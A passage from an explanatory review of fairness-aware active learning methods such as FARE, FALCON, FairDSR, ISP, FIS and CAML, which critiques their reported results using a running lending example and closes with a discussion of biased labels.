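4. For each query in the next batch, toss a coin. On heads, draw someone on whom the classifiers disagree. On tails, pick one of the two groups with equal probability and draw a random member.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget is gone, then train the final classifier on the true labels under the same constraint.

Flipping labels shows which predictions depend on a few data points. The classifiers will probably agree about a borrower far from the decision boundary but disagree about one close to it. With two classifiers, the algorithm would spread the first kind of query evenly over everyone they disagree about.

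Each group gets at least a quarter of the queries on average. For the loan consultancy, this means about 112 of the 450 remaining checks go to group B, four times its population share. The extra labels help to measure the fairness gap more precisely, so that the constraint acts on a real difference. They don't pull the model towards group B, because FARE weights the data to resemble the original pool. Among borrowers on whom all the classifiers agree, one from group B counts only about a sixteenth as much towards overall accuracy as one from group A.

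The theory concerns that measurement. For a random sample of n labels, the measured equalised odds gap (here the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates) differs from the true gap by at most about

$$\frac{22}{s\sqrt n}$$

with 95% confidence, where s is the smallest share of the sample in any combination of group and outcome. This explains why a group with few labels is a problem, and why some methods target combinations of group and label directly. But at n = 500 and s = 10%, the limit is 9.7, although a gap can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take almost five million labels, so the theory does not guarantee a fair model at any realistic budget.

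In practice, FARE subtracts 1/√n from the tolerance, where n is the number of labels. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 500 labels, the final classifier must have a measured gap of at most 0.055. The limit falls to zero at 100 labels. With fewer than 100, it is negative and no classifier can meet it, so a lender would have to relax the constraint during the first rounds.

The main experiments used logistic regression on six data sets, with a tolerance of 0.1 for the equal opportunity gap. The random baseline trained its models under the same fairness constraint. The table shows the final accuracy and gap, averaged over 100 runs.

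| Data | FARE | Random with constraint | FAL | FAL-CUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 83.1%, 0.098 | 82.5%, 0.100 | 83.2%, 0.144 | 82.2%, 0.160 |
| Bank marketing | 81.5%, 0.042 | 81.3%, 0.047 | 81.3%, 0.047 | 79.2%, 0.032 |
| German credit | 66.8%, 0.097 | 66.6%, 0.104 | 67.2%, 0.124 | 63.7%, 0.130 |
| Adult | 83.6%, 0.065 | 83.1%, 0.068 | 83.2%, 0.102 | 80.8%, 0.097 |
| COMPAS | 64.3%, 0.088 | 64.6%, 0.099 | 66.6%, 0.304 | 66.8%, 0.334 |
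| Crime | 95.9%, 0.055 | 95.0%, 0.074 | 95.5%, 0.066 | 94.7%, 0.107 |

FARE was the only method whose average gap stayed within the tolerance on every data set. PANDA, the method that learns its selection policy, exceeded the tolerance on four of the six data sets and was less accurate than FARE on all six. On the drug, Adult and crime data, random selection needed 1.4 to 2 times as many labels as FARE to reach the same accuracy. FARE brought no such saving on the bank and COMPAS data.

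Most of the fairness seems to come from the constraint. Random selection with the constraint had nearly the same gaps as FARE, and exceeded the tolerance only on German credit, by 0.004. On COMPAS, meeting the constraint lowered both methods' accuracy by about two points compared with FAL and FAL-CUR, whose gaps were more than three times as large. A lender that can train under a constraint should do that first, and treat FARE's selection rule as a way to reduce the number of labels it needs.

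Individual models can also exceed the tolerance even when the average gap is within it. On the drug data, the standard error over 100 runs was 0.006, so the gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.06. With an average of 0.098, many models must have exceeded 0.1. Some of that variation comes from small test sets, but a lender gets only one model and can't average over runs.

The evidence for reserving queries for each group comes from a synthetic data set with 10,000 people in one group and 100 in the other. FARE's gap was 0.095 with the reserved queries and 0.123 without them. The difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, which is weak support for the paper's claim that this step is "absolutely critical". In this data set, a straight boundary could separate the outcomes within each group but not in both at once, and FARE had a much smaller gap than FAL (0.095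 compared with 0.402) but much lower accuracy (58.8% compared with 90.0%).

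## Selecting by group and outcome together

A label from a disadvantaged group can still make a model less fair. If a lender approves too few people in group B, checking whether another member repaid helps if they did but may widen the gap if they defaulted. Tae and colleagues designed FALCON to select samples with a particular combination of group and outcome, such as group B members who repaid. The lender can't know a person's outcome before checking, so FALCON queries likely candidates and leaves them out of training if their outcome doesn't match the target.

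### Which labels narrow the gap

Suppose a share b of a group has a positive outcome. The model recognises a share t of these positives and a share s of the negatives. Its rate of positive predictions for the group is then

$$P(\text{positive prediction})=b\,t+(1-b)(1-s).$$

In the earlier example with 100 loan applicants per group, this gives 0.54 + 0.06 = 60% for group A and 0.35 + 0.10 = 45% for group B. The lender can't change b, but it can narrow the gap by raising t in group B or s in group A. Recognising all of group B's repayers would raise its rate from 45% to 60%. Recognising all of group A's defaulters would lower its rate from 60% to 54%. Training on more repayers from B should raise t in that group, and training on more defaulters from A should raise s in that group. Training on more defaulters from B or repayers from A would tend to widen the gap.

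The same reasoning gives targets for other measures:

| Measure | Labels to look for |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Positives from the group with fewer positive predictions, or negatives from the other group |
| Equal opportunity | Positives from the group whose positives the model recognises less often |
| Equalised odds | As for equal opportunity if that gap is larger, otherwise negatives from the group with more false positives |
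| Equal accuracy | Either outcome from the group with lower accuracy |

When the fairness goal is equal accuracy across groups, no label is unwanted, so FALCON never holds back a labeled sample. Its results for this goal were similar to those of entropy sampling.

The derivation assumes that more training examples from a combination of group and outcome make the model more accurate on that combination. Tae and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work on reweighting, which also implies that the benefit stops at some point. FALCON therefore recalculates its targets before each fairness batch. With three or more groups, it uses the two that are furthest apart.

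### Holding labels back

Once FALCON has chosen a target group and outcome, it queries people from that group, adds those with the target outcome to the training data and sets the others aside. Tae and colleagues concede that setting labels aside seems odd when they are expensive, but argue that using them would do harm. Under demographic parity, these labels directly push the groups' approval rates apart. Under equal opportunity the harm is indirect, because a model trained on many defaulters from group B may start predicting that the group's repayers will default too.

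Guessing each person's outcome from the current model would take fewer resources, but the guesses are least reliable for the people whose labels would improve the model most.

Tae and colleagues also note that the lender still has the labels and can use them later. This could matter if the gap changes direction, since group B's defaulters would then become a target. But their pseudocode has no step for bringing these labels back.

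### Choosing how much risk to take

The most useful repayer is one the model expected to default, but a search among such people mostly turns up defaulters. FALCON handles this trade-off with five risk levels from 0.3 to 0.7. At risk level r, it queries the people whose predicted probability of the target outcome is closest to 1 − r. If the target is repayers in group B and the model's probabilities are accurate, ten queries give:

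| Risk level | Predicted chance of repaying | Labels used | Labels held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

The best level differs between data sets and can change during labelling. FALCON learns it with a *multi-armed bandit*, an algorithm that divides its tries among several options while finding out which pay off. Demographic parity has two targets, so there are ten options. The bandit, called EXP3, gives each option i a weight w, initially 1, and picks it with probability

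$$p_i=(1-\gamma)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}+\frac{\gamma}{K},$$

where K is the number of options and γ sets how much the algorithm explores. The reward is the improvement in fairness on a labelled validation set, although the unlabelled pool would do for demographic parity. One batch changes fairness very little, so FALCON uses the first few batches to scale later rewards. It then divides the reward by p, which compensates options that rarely get a turn, and multiplies the option's weight by

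$$e^{\gamma\,(\text{reward}/p)/K}.$$

With ten options and γ = 0.2, each starts with a 10% chance of being chosen. If the first one tried earns the maximum reward of 1, its weight rises to 1.22. FALCON also credits half the reward to the neighbouring risk levels for the same target, whose weights rise to 1.11. The successful option then has an 11.4% chance on the next turn. FALCON learns slowly by design, because an option that does badly now may do well later. The loan consultancy's 450 remaining checks would allow only 45 batches of ten, or four or five tries per option.

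FALCON balances fairness against accuracy with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. Each batch follows the procedure above with probability λ and otherwise uses ordinary active learning by entropy sampling.

### Results on four data sets

Tae and colleagues tested FALCON on four datasets, using logistic regression and ten random seeds. Three datasets came from US census surveys, and the models predicted whether someone commutes for more than 20 minutes (TravelTime, with sex as the sensitive attribute), has a job (Employ, with disability) or earns over $50,000 (Income, with race). The fourth was COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute. On TravelTime, they started with 2,446 labels for training and 2,446 for validation, then acquired 4,000 more in batches of ten. On COMPAS, they started with 294 of each and acquired 200 more.

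The reported fairness score is one minus the largest gap between any two groups. On TravelTime, FALCON raised the demographic parity score from 0.212 before labelling to 0.966, cutting the gap from 78.8 percentage points to 3.4. FAL, which estimates how each possible label would affect fairness, scored 0.160, a gap of 84.0 points. The largest loss of accuracy in the experiments was 12 points.

The table converts the scores to gaps and adds the gap a perfect model would have, calculated from the make-up of the test data. Each cell lists the demographic parity gap, then the equal opportunity gap. D-FA2L requests labels for people on whom separate group models disagree.

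| Data | Perfect model | Before labelling | FAL | D-FA2L | FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelTime | 47.7, 0 | 78.8, 81.8 | 84.0, 86.8 | 76.3, 78.6 | 3.4, 38.4 |
| Employ | 54.0, 0 | 75.2, 83.5 | 72.5, 80.8 | 74.8, 81.9 | 35.5, 9.9 |
| Income | 53.3, 0 | 64.5, 59.8 | 63.4, 54.7 | 63.9, 56.5 | 18.4, 16.6 |
| COMPAS | 39.0, 0 | 63.5, 62.8 | 60.8, 59.7 | 62.7, 60.0 | 13.9, 7.6 |

These gaps are large because Tae and colleagues deliberately skewed the data. In the original data, a few labels were enough for near-perfect fairness, which made the methods hard to compare. In the skewed TravelTime test set, 14% of women and 62% of men have long commutes. A perfectly accurate model would therefore score only 0.52 for demographic parity, and a model with a gap of 3.4 points can't be more than 79% accurate. FALCON could have reduced the gap from 78.8 points to 47.7 by correcting mistakes, but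 the rest of the reduction required new mistakes.

The equal opportunity results are more impressive because a perfect model has no gap in true positive rates between groups. But a model can recognise more true positives just by predicting "yes" more often. Tae and colleagues don't report false positive rates for these models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from this.

FALCON was also fast. A TravelTime run took 126 seconds on average, compared with 1,420 for FAL and 179 for D-FA2L.

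### Where the gain comes from

Tae and colleagues removed parts of FALCON to see which ones mattered. These are the demographic parity gaps in percentage points:

| Version | TravelTime | Employ |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy sampling, all labels used | 86.2 | 72.6 |
| Labels held back, risk level fixed at 0.5 | 11.3 | 37.0 |
| Bandit without scaled or shared rewards | 13.7 | 38.6 |
| Bandit with scaled rewards | 4.1 | 36.5 |
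| Full FALCON | 3.4 | 35.5 |

Without held-back labels and the bandit, the TravelTime score is 0.138, worse than before labelling. Holding labels back accounts for most of the improvement. The bandit adds a little, but if its rewards are not scaled, it does slightly worse than a fixed risk level. Its main benefit may be that it needs fewer labels, since it reached a similar level of fairness on TravelTime with up to 25% fewer.

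Tae and colleagues then let the two rival methods hold labels back as well. Each cell again gives the demographic parity gap, then the equal opportunity gap:

| Data | FAL with held-back labels | D-FA2L with held-back labels | FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelTime | 4.3, 70.0 | 13.3, 64.8 | 3.4, 38.4 |
| Employ | 50.0, 27.3 | 51.4, 46.2 | 35.5, 9.9 |
| Income | 28.0, 22.3 | 31.8, 30.0 | 18.4, 16.6 |
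| COMPAS | 27.2, 41.6 | 24.0, 33.4 | 13.9, 7.6 |

Holding labels back raises FAL's parity score on TravelTime from 0.160 to 0.957, almost the same as FALCON's. FALCON keeps a clear lead on the other data sets. For equal opportunity on COMPAS, holding labels back closes only about a third of the gap between FAL and FALCON. FALCON's choice of whom to query therefore seems to matter there, perhaps because FALCON searches only the group that contains the target and so finds more usable labels.

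The missing comparison is random selection with held-back labels. It would show how much of FALCON's advantage depends on active learning at all.

### A different mix of outcomes

The version with a fixed risk level held back about 2,900 of the 4,000 labels it bought on TravelTime. Suppose that half of the 1,100 it used came from women with long commutes and half from men with short ones. Added to the starting data, they would change the share of long commutes as follows:

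| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Starting labels | 181 of 1,296 (14%) | 709 of 1,150 (62%) |
| With 1,100 selected labels | 731 of 1,846 (40%) | 709 of 1,700 (42%) |

A model trained on the second row would predict long commutes about equally often for men and women, largely regardless of which 1,100 people the algorithm selected. The actual split is unknown, but the parity result on TravelTime seems to come more from a change in the outcome mix than from better selection.

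Such a change distorts predicted probabilities. When a lender holds back some of a group's defaulters, the odds of repayment in its training data become

$$\text{training odds}=\text{true odds}\times\frac{\text{share of repayers used}}{\text{share of defaulters used}}.$$

If the lender uses all of group B's repayers but only a quarter of its defaulters, borrowers with a true 30% chance of repaying will appear to have a 63% chance. The lender would then set their interest rates too low. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) describes the same problem with repeating examples of a rare outcome. Other researchers found that this repetition leads models to overestimate the risk of that outcome.

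Training on selected outcomes probably distorts FALCON's own searches too. With the risk level fixed at 0.5, about half the labels would have been the target kind if the model's probabilities had been accurate, but only 28% were. A likely reason is that this training had made the model overestimate how common the selected outcomes were.

### Reweighting or adjusting instead

A lender can change the outcome mix without discarding any data by giving each combination of group and outcome a weight. The usual weight is the number of people the combination would contain if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the number it does contain. For the starting TravelTime data, the weights are 2.61 for women with long commutes, 0.74 for women with short ones, 0.59 for men with long ones and 1.66 for men with short ones. These weights bring the share with long commutes to 36% for both sexes before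 the lender buys any labels.

With weighting, the model could train on every label acquired later. On TravelTime it would have 6,446 training labels, compared with about 3,546 if 2,900 were held back. Weighting would probably achieve much of FALCON's gain in demographic parity, at least for logistic regression. Two weighting methods inspired FALCON, but Tae and colleagues did not test it against either of them.

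Holding labels back may still be better than weighting for large neural networks. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that, in models with more parameters than they need to fit the data, dropping majority-group examples can lower minority error where giving the minority more weight fails. A model that already fits every training example gains little from weighting them.

Weighting distorts probabilities much as withholding labels does, and it can place a heavy burden on one group. In simulations, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that weighting narrowed gaps between groups but raised the share of positives that were missed in the group where positives were more common. The increase was 6.1 percentage points when that group was a minority and 2.0 when it was the majority. FALCON could have the same effect whenever it lowers the approval rate of the group that repays more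 often.

A lender could also train the most accurate model it can on all its labels and then adjust the predictions for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared fairness methods in thousands of evaluations on tabular data in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Adjusting the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they could evaluate at every trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They did not study active learning, but their result means that anyone who wants to discard labels needs evidence that doing so works better than adjustment. If the law forbids treating groups differently when decisions are made, weighting is the natural alternative.

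Holding back labels is a bigger problem when the budget is small. If the loan consultancy held back the same share of its 450 checks as the fixed-risk version did on TravelTime, only about 124 would reach the training data. The other 326 borrowers would have gone through a background check that didn't improve the model.

### Later work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared FALCON with reweighting or with newer active learning methods. *FairBED* cites FALCON but leaves it out of the experiments. Hasan and Pradhan (2024) do the same in *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance*, although their method, DataSift, is similar. DataSift divides a pool into clusters, uses a bandit to choose one, and adds a batch to the training data only if the retrained model is fairer.

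Their results support the view that the outcome mix matters most for demographic parity. The bandit worked much better when its rewards favoured clusters in which the groups had similar outcome rates. DataSift usually brought the gap below one percentage point after adding 4% to 6% of the pool, whereas adding the whole pool never did. Another method divided its budget among the four combinations of group and outcome to reduce the model's loss, and it generally failed to improve fairness. Targeting combinations therefore isn't enough if the aim is only to predict each of them better.

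Hasan and Pradhan also show that such selection can go too far. When they simply added the people with the largest estimated effect on fairness, the model for one census data set became biased in the other direction. On another data set, the model reached parity but lost nearly 23% of its accuracy, because the chosen people came mostly from one group and their data added little new information.

DataSift doesn't solve the lender's problem, because it assumes that someone has already acquired the pool. Discarding a batch then costs nothing, and the outcome rates within each cluster can be known in advance. A lender that knows the outcomes of its old loans meets these conditions for a trial run. It could replay FALCON's queries and train four models on the results: one with all the labels, one with the unwanted labels held back, one with all the labels reweighted, and one with all the labels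 and adjusted predictions. Repeating this with randomly chosen queries would show whether FALCON's selection rule improves the results.

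## Selecting when group membership is not recorded

Many of the selection rules above require each person's group membership. A lender may never have collected it, some borrowers may have declined to give it, or the law may restrict its use. BALD narrowed the gaps in the coloured-letters experiment without using colour, but the researchers still needed the colours to measure those gaps.

The EU AI Act provides a legal basis for processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity and health, to detect and correct bias. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, amendments that took effect in 2026 extended this basis from developers of high-risk systems to other developers and to organisations that use AI systems. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) objected that the proposed changes made sensitive data easier to process instead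 of placing stronger duties on developers and users, and called this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination.

### How wrong guesses change a measured gap

A lender without group records could train a classifier to guess each borrower's group from other features, such as their address. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with approval rates of 60% and 45%, and the classifier guesses correctly for 80% of each group. If its mistakes are unrelated to the loan decisions, the lender sees:

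| | Actually in A | Actually in B | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred A | 80 | 20 | 57% |
| Inferred B | 20 | 80 | 48% |

The true gap is 15 percentage points, but the measured gap is only 9, because each inferred group contains people from the other. In general,

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}\times\big[P(A\mid\text{inferred }A)-P(A\mid\text{inferred }B)\big].$$

The bracket here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but it is much smaller when one group is small. If group B makes up 6% of 1,000 borrowers, the same classifier puts 48 people from group B and 188 from group A in inferred group B. The bracket falls to 0.19 and the measured gap falls to under 3 points.

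Errors in inferring group membership also skew selection. If the consultancy split its 450 remaining checks equally between the two inferred groups, only about 49 would go to actual members of group B, instead of the 225 they would get if the split used true membership.

The lender could divide the measured gap by the bracketed term to recover the true gap, but it needs to know some people's actual groups to estimate that term. The correction also fails if the classifier's mistakes are related to the loan decisions. In the first example, suppose the lender refuses all 20 members of group A whom the classifier puts in B, and approves all 20 members of B whom it puts in A. The measured approval rates become 80% and 25%, a gap of 55 points. This could happen if the classifier and the lending model both rely on income.

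### Using only confident inferences

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, use inferred groups only when the classifier is fairly sure of them. Their method, FairDSR, works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict group membership, using people whose group is known.
2. Run it several times on everyone else, with different parts switched off at random, and average the predicted probabilities.
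3. Calculate the entropy of each average and keep the people for whom it is below a threshold.
4. Train the outcome model on these people under a fairness constraint, treating their inferred groups as real.

The reasoning is that a model can't easily discriminate against people whose features don't reveal their group. A second version keeps everyone but gives more weight to people with confident inferences. A third trains only on people with uncertain inferences and applies no fairness constraint.

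Kenfack and colleagues tested these versions with logistic regression on several data sets, treating group membership as known for 20% of people. The table gives accuracy, then the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps in percentage points, averaged over seven runs.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.1%, 17.1, 8.8 | 68.1%, 28.5, 32.5 |
| Constraint, true groups | 82.9%, 0.5, 2.1 | 63.4%, 3.2, 3.9 |
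| Constraint, all inferred groups | 82.9%, 0.9, 2.4 | 63.4%, 4.9, 9.9 |
| Constraint, confident inferences only | 83.0%, 0.7, 1.5 | 67.6%, 8.5, 6.7 |
| Constraint, weighted by confidence | 84.6%, 3.2, 5.0 | 67.2%, 2.7, 6.9 |
| Uncertain inferences only, no constraint | 82.5%, 10.6, 6.5 | 67.1%, 27.2, 30.0 |

Leaving out uncertain inferences made almost no difference on Adult. On COMPAS, it raised accuracy by about 4 points but also widened the demographic parity gap. The weighted version did better on COMPAS, with nearly the same accuracy and a much smaller gap. The last row casts some doubt on the reasoning behind the method, since training on people with uncertain inferences still produced a very unfair model on COMPAS.

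An inference can also count as "confident" when it is still fairly uncertain. The best threshold corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the inferred group on Adult, but only about 71% on COMPAS.

Kenfack and colleagues also tried conformal prediction on Adult. They built a set of possible groups for each person and counted the inference as confident if the set contained exactly one group. Applying the fairness constraint only to people with confident inferences gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than using all the inferred groups. The best trade-off came at 95% coverage, the highest level they tested.

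However, with 95% coverage, more than 5% of the single-group sets can be wrong. If half the people get a set containing both groups, those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors fall in the other half, where the error rate could be 10%. The rate could be far higher among members of a small group. Calibrating separately for each true group would limit the error rate in each, but requires enough people known to belong to each group.

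Training on the people with uncertain conformal sets, without a fairness constraint, cut the parity gap on Adult from 8 points to 0.9, but accuracy fell from 82% to 77%. The gap may have shrunk simply because the model predicted fewer high incomes, since predicting none would be about 75% accurate. The same may be true of ReSGrAL's smaller gap on this data.

FairDSR is used to choose where to apply a fairness constraint, not whom to label. A lender could use FairDSR's confident inferences of group membership to set each group's share of the labelling queries, but this would favour people who are typical of their group, such as those living in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to it.

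The method still needs some borrowers' true groups to train the classifier and to measure the final gap. Using 20% of the consultancy's borrowers would mean learning the groups of 2,000 people, although Kenfack and colleagues report that their results held with 5%, which would be 500 people. These people need a background check only if the lender wants to measure a gap that depends on repayment. A classifier trained on borrowers who disclosed their group may also work less well on those who declined, and inferring what they chose not to disclose raises an ethical problem.

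### Training a model to recognise where it is weak

Introspective Self-play (ISP), by Liu and colleagues, looks for people the model would predict badly if it had not seen their labels. It responds to the argument that uncertainty estimates fail under misleading correlations. ISP has three steps:

1. Split the labelled data into ten parts and train a model on each part. For each person, compare the prediction of the model that saw their label with the predictions of the nine that didn't.
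2. Train a new network to predict both the outcome and the size of this difference.
3. Query people from the pool using the new network's uncertainty.

The difference in step 1 is meant to distinguish a lack of similar examples from noise. Suppose two borrowers repaid, and models trained without their labels gave each a 40% chance of repaying. A model trained on the first borrower's label gives that borrower a 90% chance, which suggests that the other models lacked similar examples. A model trained on the second borrower's label gives that borrower only a 45% chance, probably because similar borrowers often default. The differences are 50 and 5 points, although the original errors were the same. This works only if the models don't memorise individual labels, so Liu and colleagues stop training early.

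Predicting the difference in step 2 makes the network keep features that distinguish poorly represented people, even if those features don't help predict the outcome. The network can then be uncertain about similar people in the pool.

In one test on 32,561 census records, Liu and colleagues started with 2,500 labels and added 1,500 in each of eight rounds. The small groups were high earners who were women or not white. The table shows the share of these people each method found and the accuracy of a final model that gave extra weight to people identified as poorly represented. The average accuracies are calculated from the paper's combined scores.

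| Method | Uses group labels | Small-group members found | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Yes | 47.5% | 83.3% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary network | No | 79.1% | 81.4% | 65.8% |
| ISP | No | 83.9% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| ISP | Yes | 90.7% | 79.6% | 77.4% |

Without group labels, ISP raised worst-group accuracy by 9.5 points over the ordinary network but lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points. It selected only slightly more members of the small groups, so better selection probably explains only part of the gain. The paper's results with and without the final weighting support this. The mean of average and worst-group accuracy was 69.2% with random selection and no weighting, 71.9% with ISP's selection alone, and 77.0% with ISP's selection and weighting.

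Without group labels, querying the people for whom ISP predicts the largest difference found only 70.8% of the small groups, fewer than querying by the same network's uncertainty. When group labels are available, the network can predict small-group membership directly, and querying by that prediction found 96.7%.

Incomplete group labels can be worse than none. In a toxicity detection task with 405,130 online comments, ISP reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.7% without group labels and 50.6% with them. A comment counted as mentioning an identity only if all the raters agreed, so the labels missed many comments that plausibly did.

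ISP can choose queries without group data, but tuning the final model for the worst group requires that data. Liu and colleagues tried 420 combinations of weight and threshold to trace the best trade-offs between average and worst-group accuracy. A lender that doesn't know anyone's group couldn't tell which combination to use. The method also needs more labels than the loan consultancy has. With a seed set of 50, each of the ten models in step 1 would train on five borrowers.

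### Scoring examples with a small group-labelled set

A lender that knows the groups and outcomes of a few people can use this data to judge which other people's outcomes are worth learning. In *Fairness Without Harm*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate how training on a new example would change accuracy and fairness on a small validation set. Only the people in this set need group labels.

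Their method, Fair Influential Sampling (FIS), estimates the effect of one training step without carrying it out. If g(x) is the gradient of the loss on a new example x, the step changes the model's parameters by −ηg(x), where η is the step size. The change in unfairness on the validation set is then approximately

$$-\eta\; g(x)\cdot g_{\text{fair}},$$

where the second gradient is that of a smooth measure of unfairness, summed over the validation set. Replacing it with the gradient of the validation loss gives the effect on accuracy.

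Suppose a model has two parameters, η is 0.1 and a borrower's gradient is (2, −1). If the fairness gradient is (0.5, 0.2), their product is 0.8 and unfairness should fall by 0.08. If the gradient of the validation loss is (−0.3, 0.4), the product is −1 and the loss should rise by 0.1. FIS would reject this borrower because it selects only from examples that should worsen neither fairness nor accuracy. Among those, it queries the ones with the largest expected fairness gain.

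The borrower's gradient depends on an outcome the lender doesn't know yet, so FIS uses a guess, usually the label the model predicts. Like expected unfairness, FIS therefore undervalues members of group B who repaid when the model predicted they wouldn't, but it gives the unlikely outcome no weight.

After buying the true labels, FIS recalculates the scores and keeps querying until it has enough examples that pass. The budget appears to count only the examples it keeps, so the lender could pay for more labels than reported.

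Pang and colleagues compared FIS with random selection on photographs of celebrities and two tabular data sets. The table gives accuracy and the demographic parity gap in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Sensitive attribute | Random | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: is the person young? | Gender | 76.3%, 15.8 | 76.3%, 10.4 |
| Adult: high income? | Age | 76.5%, 20.9 | 76.6%, 21.4 |
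| COMPAS: reoffending? | Race | 68.9%, 30.5 | 69.0%, 29.9 |

FIS narrowed the gap on the photographs but made no clear difference on the tabular data, which is closer to lending data. Even the photograph result is uncertain, because the gap had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over the three runs. On another task, recognising smiles, the paper reports a gap of 8.4 points for FIS in one place and 12.2 in another, compared with 13.2 for random selection.

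The default validation sets contained 1,996 photographs, 1,800 people from Adult and 247 from COMPAS. Cutting the COMPAS set to a twentieth (about 12 people) gave a parity gap of 28.9 points, compared with 31.3 for the full set in the same test. If data from 12 people guides the selection as well as data from 247, the fairness score probably contributes little on COMPAS.

The validation set may also be more useful for training than for selection. Pang and colleagues selected samples at random, then trained further on the validation set with a penalty for unfairness. On Adult, this gave 76.2% accuracy and a gap of 16.1 points, compared with about 20 for FIS. On COMPAS, it cut the gap to 13.6 points, but accuracy fell to 60.4%.

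A validation set of 247 borrowers would use about half of the consultancy's 500 checks, because FIS needs their outcomes as well as their groups. The consultancy would also need other borrowers with known groups to measure the final gap, since FIS would already have used the validation set to choose its training data.

### Learning from the sequence of queries

Labelling an example that contradicts a misleading shortcut may achieve little if thousands of other examples support the shortcut. A large network can also memorise the exceptions and keep using the shortcut for everyone else. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Chew and Wang, 2026) therefore changes how a model trains on queried examples rather than which examples it queries.

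Their method, CAML, uses each new batch to test what the model learns from the earlier data. With one batch, it minimises

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the average loss on each set of data. The second term is the loss on the new batch after a trial training step on the old data. Suppose the old data suggest that graduates repay and others don't, while the new batch contains many non-graduates who repaid. A step that strengthens the shortcut raises the loss on the new batch, whereas a step that strengthens a feature useful for both sets lowers it. CAML therefore favours parameters for which learning from the old data also helps with the new.

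Each later batch adds another term to the objective, and the trial step for that batch uses the whole objective from the previous round. Earlier queries therefore affect how the model learns from later ones.

Chew and Wang tested CAML on four data sets with misleading correlations. Dominoes pairs photographs of objects with handwritten digits, and the digit is the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the background is the shortcut, and SpuCo adds dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. In CivilComments, mentions of an identity are a shortcut for predicting toxicity. The networks were pretrained, and each run started with 4,500 labels and added five batches of 100.

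The table shows the largest improvement on each data set, averaged over three runs. The accuracies are for examples that contradict the shortcut. CoreSet selects examples that cover the range of the data, and BADGE combines uncertainty with variety.

| Data | Selection rule | Ordinary training | CAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | CoreSet | 41.0% | 68.8% |
| Waterbirds | BADGE | 39.1% | 69.0% |
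| SpuCo | BADGE | 33.5% | 47.8% |
| CivilComments | CoreSet | 39.1% | 63.1% |

These gains are large, but much of the improvement may come from giving queried examples more weight. CAML adds the average loss on each batch of 100 to the average loss on the 4,500 starting examples, so each queried example counts 45 times as much as a starting one. If 54% of queried examples contradict the shortcut, as with CoreSet, and 4% of the starting examples do, these exceptions make up about 9% of the training data but get about 46% of the weight under CAML. Chew and Wang did not compare CAML with ordinary training that used the same weights.

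Weighting probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. On CivilComments, CAML raised accuracy from 40.1% to 49.2% even with random queries, and giving random queries more weight shouldn't change the share of exceptions much. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the examples that follow the shortcut, so it is unclear whether the model got worse on them.

CAML selects samples and trains without group labels, but measuring its gains required knowing which test examples contradicted the shortcut. To run the same test, a lender would need to know some borrowers' groups and might also have to identify the shortcut.

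CAML is also designed for a different balance of old and new labels than the consultancy's, where queried borrowers would make up 90% of the training data even without extra weight.

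## Checking for biased labels and auditing the final model

Recorded outcomes are a good test of a model only if the records are right. If they are wrong more often for one group, a test set drawn from the same records contains the same errors and won't reveal them. A lender therefore needs to check its labels before using them to audit the model.

### Where label bias comes from

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, compare the recorded label with the true value of the quantity the model is meant to predict. Labels are biased if the two match more often in one group than in another:

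$$P(\text{recorded}=\text{true}\mid\text{in group }g)\neq P(\text{recorded}=\text{true}\mid\text{not in group }g).$$

Nobody can tell from the recorded data alone whether the labels are biased, because that depends on the model's purpose. Census incomes may be accurate records of pay but biased measures of skill if employers pay women less for the same work.

Label bias can come from a poor choice of proxy. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and co-workers examined a US algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used health costs as the label for health needs. Black patients often had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

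Bias can also arise when the label measures the right thing but less accurately in one group. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen through the skin, and they missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. A model trained on these readings would learn the same errors.

The third source is annotators' prejudice or ignorance. Annotators are more likely to call a tweet offensive if it is in African American English, partly because some terms that are offensive when outsiders use them mean something different among speakers of the dialect.

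A label can have several of these problems at once. Promotion, for example, is an imperfect proxy for ability and also reflects managers' prejudices. In lending, if staff gave late payers in one group more time to catch up, the lender would record fewer defaults in that group.

The formula misses some biased labels. Suppose a lender wrongly records 10% of group A as having repaid and 10% of group B as having defaulted. The labels are right for 90% of each group, so the formula shows no bias, although every error favours group A. A lender should therefore count false repayments and false defaults separately.

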